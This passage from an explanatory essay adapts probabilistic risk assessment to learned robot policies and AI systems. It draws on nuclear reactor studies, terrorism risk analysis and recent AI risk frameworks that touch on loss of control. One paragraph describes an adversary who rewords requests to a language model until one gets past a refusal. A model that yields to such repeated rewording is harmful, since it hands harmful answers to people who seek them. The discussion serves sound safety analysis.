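| What starts the danger | An event outside the car | The car's own failure |
| Measure of failure | Probability per event | Rate per hour |
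| How the policy alters its exposure | It meets more or fewer events | It spends more or less time in the situation |

In continuous mode, the policy influences both numbers in the first bracket. The warehouse robot spent 500 hours a year beside people with a limit of 2 failures per million hours, which gives 0.001 accidents a year. If it learned to spend another 1,500 hours a year moving slowly beside people, with 0.2 failures per million hours during that time, its overall failure rate would drop by two thirds to 0.65 per million hours, but its accidents would rise to 0.0013 a year. This is the same problem as with the 900 easy encounters, except that the robot adds low-risk hours instead of low-risk events.

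Werling and colleagues dismissed the falling tree as too rare to need a safeguard, but they say that situations in continuous mode always need a safety requirement because they take up so much of the driving time. They place the lane-change feature in this group. A vehicle may be alongside the car for much of a journey, and a wrong decision to change lanes could come at any moment during that time.

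Popov and colleagues' simulation gives the driving policy a failure rate while the car is in hazardous states, which resembles continuous mode. Because the time spent in those states came from human drivers, the results may not apply to a policy that drives differently. At the same failure rate, a policy that spent half as much time in hazardous states would have about half as many accidents.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems from which the car industry derived ISO 26262, has a similar division. In low-demand mode, a safety function has to act no more than once a year, and engineers specify its average probability of failure per demand. If it has to act more often, or all the time, they specify dangerous failures per hour. Each integrity level has a range on both scales:

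| Integrity level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

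The scales roughly agree at one demand a year. At that rate, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand is about 1.1 failures per 100 million hours, since a year has 8,760 hours.

Above that frequency, using the wrong one gives a very different answer. People step into the warehouse robot's path 1,000 times a year, and its conditional limit is 5 collisions per million encounters. On the low-demand scale, this is stricter than the highest level. But if the robot runs around the clock, the limit allows 0.005 collisions in 8,760 hours, or about 6 in 10 million hours, which is only level 2. A policy that learned to avoid nine out of ten of these encounters could be ten times as likely to fail in each remaining one and keep the same hourly collision rate.

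A rate per hour also suits a policy better than a probability per decision. The humanoid robot that makes 50 decisions a second makes 180,000 an hour, so a limit of 2 failures in a million hours would mean one bad decision in 90 billion. The robot's surroundings barely change between successive decisions, and one misjudgment may last for many steps. Counting each decision as a separate test would exaggerate how much evidence an hour of testing provides.

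### Events that also disable the response

Nuclear analysts count faults that the plant itself causes as initiating events. If a control system wrongly shuts a valve and the reactor trips, they estimate how likely the safety systems are to cope. A designer can treat a policy's swerve in the same way if the robot has a separate safeguard. Suppose the robot swerves towards somebody twice in 100,000 hours, and an independent emergency stop fails in one out of 10 cases. That gives 2 collisions in a million hours, which meets the limit. Without the stop, almost every swerve might end in a collision, and the policy would have to swerve about a tenth as often to meet the limit.

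Multiplying initiating-event frequency by conditional failure probability is safe only if the fault that starts the event leaves the response intact. US reactor design rules require control and protection systems to be separate enough that adequate protection remains if a single control component fails. This separation is harder to demonstrate in digital systems. Liu, Ma and Lane note that conventional PRA models represent dependencies between hardware and software poorly.

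Some initiating events, by their nature, impair the systems that respond to them. Idaho National Laboratory separates 26 categories of events that could affect a plant's ability to remove heat after a shutdown from general transients, which do not affect it. One of the 26 is the loss of component cooling water, which carries heat away from pumps and other equipment. Losing it can force the reactor to shut down and also stop the pumps that would help cool the core.

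Rare events can matter more than common ones. Johnson and Ma found four partial losses of component cooling water in about 2,952 reactor-critical-years, which gives a frequency of 0.0015 a year. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a loss of cooling water leads to core damage one time in 1,000 and an ordinary trip one time in a million. Losses of cooling water then contribute 1.5 in a million per year to the core damage frequency. Trips, at 0.43 a year, contribute 0.43 in a million, less than a third as much, even though they happen nearly 300 times as often.

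The core damage sum handles these events correctly as long as the analyst calculates the conditional probability for that particular event. In the event tree for a loss of cooling water, the analyst must treat the pumps that depend on it as already failed instead of giving them their usual reliability. Events can also be hard to classify. Johnson and Ma count a single trip under more than one heading if several important systems failed during it, and Idaho's engineers had to judge whether a failure tens of minutes after a trip should be counted with it.

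A learned policy may have many faults that both cause an event and prevent the response to it. If the robot swerves toward a person in shadow because it mistakes them for a clear path, it will probably also fail to brake. Suppose such swerves happen twice in 100,000 hours. If the emergency stop uses the same camera and a similar neural network, it could fail in 9 out of 10 of these cases instead of 1 out of 10, and collisions would rise from 2 to 18 per million hours. Tests in which somebody steps out in front of the robot might not reveal this, because the stop could still fail in only 1 out of 10 of them. The tester needs swerves that the policy caused itself, and collecting 30 would take 1.5 million hours of real or simulated driving.

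## What if a dangerous situation is missing from the list or chosen by an adversary?

An initiating event missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated core damage frequency, however often it happens and however likely it is to lead to core damage. The warehouse calculation has the same gap because its target of 0.01 collisions a year covers only people stepping out, loads shifting and sensors failing.

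Even if a situation is on the list and its arrival rate is well measured, that rate describes only how often the situation arises by chance. An adversary who wants the policy to fail can cause it on purpose.

### What the early reactor studies left out

Before 1975, engineers judged a reactor's safety largely by whether it could survive a break in one of its largest coolant pipes. Siu and colleagues describe how the Reactor Safety Study contradicted this view by showing that a less severe accident, such as a small pipe break, could contribute more to the total risk if it happened often enough. Four years later, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let coolant escape much as a small break would.

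The same study covered fire only briefly. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned electrical cables that served several safety systems at once, and the study's final version included only a cursory analysis of it. Analysts then developed detailed fire models and used them in industry-funded studies of the Zion and Indian Point plants.

Shutdown was another gap. A French study in 1990 found that core damage frequency during shutdown or low-power operation could, under some conditions, be comparable to the frequency at full power. The NRC responded by commissioning similar analyses of two US plants. Johnson and Ma's frequencies cover only critical operation, so a sum that uses only them still omits shutdown.

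The numbers on the early lists proved more reliable. Analysts often had to guess the frequencies of initiating events, and Siu and colleagues report that later counts showed these guesses were too high. Component failure rates in older studies broadly matched operating records. Errors in the listed terms could make the total too high or too low, but omissions could only make it too low.

In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami it caused flooded emergency generators. Three reactors suffered core damage. One earthquake therefore caused the loss of both power supplies, a link that the three-factor calculation for a station blackout leaves out.

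Critics complained that risk assessments had not predicted this scenario. Siu and colleagues reply that assessments don't make predictions. A model of two fair dice shows that 7 is the most likely total, without implying that the next roll will be a 7. They add that analysts leave out some scenarios because they seem unimportant to the decision, and others because nobody knew enough to include them.

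The comparison with dice answers only part of the complaint. A dice model lists every total that can come up, so an unlikely roll doesn't count against it, but a total missing from the list would.

It also matters whether an event is missing or is listed with too low a probability. *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (2011), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accepts that the probability of a tsunami seriously damaging the plant was extremely small. It recommends adding what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls a "possibilistic" approach, which considers worst cases as well as likely ones. The NRC's station blackout rule similarly requires plants to withstand a blackout. Such a rule protects people when analysts have underestimated an event's frequency, but not when nobody has thought of the event.

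### Counting accidents instead of calculating them

The physicist M. V. Ramana criticized the method more broadly in *Fukushima* (2011), also in the Bulletin. He argued that severe accidents had happened much more often than the models predicted, and that the models poorly account for single events that disable several safety systems. He concluded that catastrophic accidents are inevitable, because designers and analysts cannot envision every way a complex system can fail.

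After Fukushima, several researchers estimated core damage frequency by dividing the number of accidents by the years of operation. Siu and colleagues collected these estimates, which range from about 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The table gives four of them.

| Reactors included | Damaged reactors counted | Reactor-years | Estimate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 2 in 1,000 |
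| All power reactors, broad definition of an accident | 11 | 14,400 | 8 in 10,000 |
| All power reactors, doubtful cases removed | 6 | 15,400 | 4 in 10,000 |
| All power reactors, only the most severe releases | 4 | 14,500 | 2 in 10,000, after a downward adjustment |

Recent risk assessments of US boiling-water reactors give estimates between 4 and 80 in a million. The highest statistical estimate is 25 times the top of that range and 500 times the bottom.

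Siu and colleagues object that dividing accidents by years treats all the reactors as if they had the same design and had never changed. The broad count includes an experimental sodium-cooled reactor and Chernobyl, whose design has no counterpart among US power plants. Even among US boiling-water reactors, the assessed risk varies by a factor of 20. Operators have also made many changes since Three Mile Island, and the assessed core damage frequencies of US plants have generally fallen.

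The count for Fukushima's type of reactor is especially weak because it treats three meltdowns at one site as three independent accidents. Counting them as one gives 1 / 1,900, or about 5 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If every such reactor had the highest recent US figure, 8 in 100,000, the chance of at least one accident in 1,900 reactor-years would be 14 percent, so one accident would not be very surprising. With the lowest US figure, the chance would be less than 1 percent.

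The worldwide record is harder to reconcile with the US assessments. The median risk for the 61 US units that Siu and colleagues examined is about 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If every reactor in the world had always had that risk, 15,400 reactor-years would produce 0.77 accidents on average. The six damaged reactors in the table's third row were in four accidents, and the chance of four or more at that rate is below 1 percent. Past reactors worldwide were probably more dangerous than US plants now appear to be, but the count can't show how much of the gap comes from worse plants and how much from events missing from the assessments.

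The US record alone is too short to show whether the recent assessments are accurate. One accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years gives a 90 percent range for the accident rate of 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which includes most of the assessments' estimates.

The regulator is right that a world average is a poor estimate of the risk at any one plant. But its reply doesn't address missing events, because even a detailed model of one plant leaves out events that nobody thought of, and improvements after each accident mostly fix the problems it revealed. Siu and colleagues concede that a large gap between the two kinds of estimate should prompt analysts to examine their usual practices. Ramana's conclusion also goes beyond his evidence. An incomplete list means the true total may be higher than the calculated one, but it doesn't show how much higher, or that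 a catastrophe is inevitable.

### A class for everything else

A designer can make room for unlisted situations by adding one more term to the warehouse sum:

F = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + λ₃p₃ + λ₀p₀

Here λ₀ is the arrival rate of dangerous situations that fit no listed class, and p₀ is the probability that the policy fails in one. This catch-all class also needs a share of the target. Suppose the designer reserves 0.002 of the 0.01 collisions a year for it and cuts each of the other shares by a fifth. The conditional limits become 4 in a million for somebody stepping out, 3.2 in 10,000 for load shifts and 8 in 1,000 for sensor failures.

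Nobody can test the policy in situations that nobody has thought of, so the cautious choice is to assume that it always fails in them, as BMW's engineers did for the falling tree. With p₀ equal to 1, unlisted situations can be allowed to arise at most 0.002 times a year per robot, or once in 500 years. Only an operating record can support such a figure. If no unlisted situation arises, the formula for sparse data brings the estimated rate down to 0.002 after 250 robot-years, but showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that would take 1,500 robot-years. A fleet of 100 robots would need 15 years to build up that record, and people would be exposed to the risk throughout.

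More likely, the robots will meet something new. Suppose that during the first year of a 100-robot fleet, a visiting child chases one robot and another robot skids on spilled oil. The owner adds both kinds of event to the list. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of kinds seen exactly once to estimate how often new kinds will appear. Two such kinds in 100 robot-years suggest that new kinds will arise about 2 / 100 = 0.02 times per robot-year. To stay within the reserved share of 0.002, the robot may fail in at most 1 in 10 of these events (0.002 / 0.02).

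The policy may not handle an unlisted situation safely, but a separate safeguard might. For example, an emergency stop that reacts to any object within a metre doesn't have to recognize the object. The designer can also roughly estimate p₀ by training a version of the policy without one of the listed classes and testing it on that class. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a situation that somebody thought to list is likely to be less strange than one that nobody did.

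The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the warehouse stays the same, and it depends on how finely the owner sorts incidents. If the owner files the skid under "load shifts while braking", there is only one new kind and the estimate halves. The estimate also depends on someone noticing the incidents. A robot that fails to see a person and misses her by luck leaves no trace in its own log, so the owner needs another source, such as ceiling cameras or staff reports.

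### What AI risk researchers keep from the nuclear method

Listing situations is much harder for general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind chatbots, than for a robot that carries goods along aisles. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, keep the step-by-step structure of the nuclear method. Assessors break a harmful scenario into stages and estimate the probability of each stage given the ones before it. In a simplified example,

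P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Assessors use event trees to work forward from something the system can do, and fault trees to work backward from a harm.

The framework leaves out much of what nuclear analysts use to estimate frequencies and probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues don't use component failure rates, which a neural network doesn't have, and they argue that past failures are a poor guide to systems that gain new abilities. They compare the assessor's task to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. An AI system may also cause harm by succeeding at something people don't want, whereas a nuclear analyst mainly looks for failures.

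Assessors choose from nine likelihood bands instead of giving single probabilities. The bands run from a chance of at least 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion. Assessors combine the band with one of six severity levels to get a risk level from 0 to 9, and record their evidence and assumptions.

Wisakanto and colleagues also think a complete list of hazards is impossible. In their method, assessors sample hazards systematically, using a classification of what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and whom it could affect. For each entry, the assessors ask what new harm would become possible if that one feature were as strong as it plausibly could be. To allow for dangers that nobody can foresee, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend adding an ample margin to the risk estimate and reassessing the risk repeatedly.

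Unlike the nuclear method, the framework scores a group of scenarios by the highest risk level among them instead of a sum. This keeps a severe scenario from being averaged away, but ten scenarios at the same level score no worse than one. A developer therefore could not check the result against a limit on total risk, which is the purpose of the core damage sum. Wisakanto and colleagues leave testing of the framework's hazard coverage and its consistency across assessors to future studies.

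Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop with 22 experts about catastrophic misuse of AI and loss of control over it. They take inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study's method of breaking an accident into smaller events, but reject its assumption that analysts can identify the ways of failing in advance. Wisakanto co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent.

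Workshop participants concluded that many current risk models may give only lower bounds because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Jackson and colleagues consider a lower bound useful for finding the main routes to harm or comparing safeguards, but less suitable for setting a threshold or showing that a system is safe. The reactor record only partly supports treating incomplete totals as lower bounds. A total that omits scenarios can still be too high if the listed terms are overestimated, as early guesses about initiating-event frequencies often were.

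Ignoring links between steps can also cause large errors. A model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs that might be linked, and one with 10 parameters has 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat the parameters as independent, even though a system that is good at one step of a harmful task will probably be good at others. If a scenario has five steps, each with a probability of 0.1, the probability that all five succeed is 1 in 100,000 if the steps are independent and 1 in 10 if they always succeed or fail together.

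AI risk models also rest on far less evidence than reactor models, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. The workshop participants suggested checking parts of a model against experiments and tracking its assumptions so that someone notices when one becomes false. They generally agreed that models should be updated when new evidence appears, such as a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable system, and not only on a fixed schedule. They also suggested sharing incident reports through a system like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, since companies may be reluctant to give reports directly to a regulator.

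### When somebody chooses the situation

The original limits allow the warehouse robot to hit a person in 1 out of 100 sensor failures near people, because such failures happen only once in ten years. Suppose someone who wants to cause an accident disables the sensors near a person 50 times a year. A policy exactly at its limit would then cause 0.5 collisions a year, which is 50 times the target for the whole robot. The lopsided policy, which hits a person in 8 out of 100 of these failures, would cause four collisions a year.

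Against an adversary who makes N attempts a year and knows the policy's weaknesses, the expected number of collisions is

N × (highest p_z among the classes the adversary can bring about)

Historical arrival rates no longer apply when an adversary chooses the situation. Worse, the rule F_z / λ_z allows the highest conditional failure probability for the rarest dangers, so a table of conditional limits shows an adversary which situations have the loosest limits. A class average also offers little protection, because an adversary would choose the hardest cases in the class, such as stepping out at a blind corner.

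The same reasoning applies to language models, because an ordinary user may give up after a refusal, but someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63 percent. The highest failure probability among all possible requests therefore matters more than the average over typical ones.

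### The argument over terrorism risk

Risk analysts have had this argument before. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security used methods based on the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, threat is the probability of an attack and vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, so they correspond to an arrival rate and a conditional failure probability. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) argues that methods based on this formula can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most.

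In 2010, Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, so the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from that of an earthquake or a pump failure. They considered expected loss a useful first indicator of risk.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can react to the assessment. They imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work, so the middle attack becomes the most likely. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the defender rates most likely to succeed, even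 a random ranking becomes self-fulfilling.

The probability that an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker. An attacker who waits for good conditions succeeds more often than one who attacks at the first opportunity. Similarly, someone trying to make a robot fail could wait for poor light, which would raise the failure probability even though the robot's policy stayed the same.

Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox give an example in which an attacker can attempt only one of two attacks, A or B. Both sides initially believe that A has a 30 percent chance of success and B a 60 percent chance. If either attack succeeded against no defense, it would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for each. The table gives the expected deaths calculated from these figures.

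| What the attacker can find out first | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would each succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A conventional analysis predicts attack B and spends the whole budget defending against it. That is right if the attacker can learn nothing, but an attacker who finds out that B would fail switches to A, so defending against both is better. The last row assumes that the attacker chooses A if both would succeed.

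When the defender doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defense with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that means defending against both, which has a worst case of 144,000 expected deaths instead of 342,000. But if the attacker turns out to know nothing, this defense results in 60,000 more expected deaths than the alternative, so the choice depends heavily on which possibilities the defender takes seriously.

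In Brown and Cox's example, the probability of a successful attack rises from 0.6 to 0.72 when the attacker can research both options. The attacker sometimes calls off the attack, so the probability of some attack falls from 1 to 0.72, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds. These numbers don't support Brown and Cox's further suggestion that the cancelled attacks make risk lowest in this case.

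Brown and Cox accept that a defender can model an attacker, for example with a tree that includes what the attacker might learn and how they would respond. But they object to fixing the probability of attack first and then choosing defenses as if that probability would stay the same. In 2008, Cox had proposed that the defender instead predict the attacker's best response to each possible defense and choose a defense with those responses in mind.

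The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found the three factors a suitable framework for breaking risk into parts, but cited Cox's paper when warning of pitfalls that could invalidate the results. That seems right, because the framework helps an analyst ask separate questions about attacks, defenses and damage, but multiplying the estimates is misleading when each depends on the others.

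### Planning for a defined adversary

Nuclear regulators mostly avoid estimating how often somebody will attack a plant, and the NRC's 1986 safety goals do not cover sabotage. Instead, NRC rules define a "design basis threat", the adversary that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. It includes a well-trained armed group, possibly with help from an insider, as well as vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The exact numbers and weapons are secret. At least once every three years, guards at each plant face a mock attack, which tests how well they do once an attack has begun.

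Like a conditional core damage probability (CCDP), this test assumes the event has occurred. A plant cannot pass by arguing that attacks are rare, just as it cannot meet the station blackout rule by arguing that blackouts are rare.

The designer of a learned policy could do the same by stating what the adversary can change, what they know about the policy and how many attempts they can make. Suppose the warehouse owner plans for 100 attempts a year and allows 0.002 collisions from them. The policy may then fail in at most 2 in 100,000 attempts, whichever class the adversary chooses. For sensor failures, that is 500 times stricter than the original limit of 1 in 100. The proof in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* has a suitable form because it allows for an adversary who picks the contexts.

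The number 100 is still a guess, but the owner can partly control how many attempts an adversary gets. A warehouse can stop a robot and investigate after the first case of tampering, and a company that runs a language model can suspend accounts that repeatedly seek harmful answers. The limit per attempt can be looser if an adversary gets only a few attempts.

The definition of the adversary can also be incomplete. The design basis threat does not include the deliberate crash of a large airliner, which the NRC addresses in separate requirements. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current AI risk models describe one likely attack against fixed defenses, even though attackers and defenders adapt to each other, sometimes within hours. An owner who blocks one way of disabling the sensors should expect the adversary to try another.

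Testing against an adversary also requires searching for the cases where the policy is weakest, whereas a tester for chance events can draw cases in proportion to how often they arise. Wisakanto and colleagues note that a search that finds no weakness doesn't prove there is none, because the testers may not have looked in the right place. A search therefore gives only a lower bound on the policy's highest failure probability, and an adversary with more time or skill may find a worse case.
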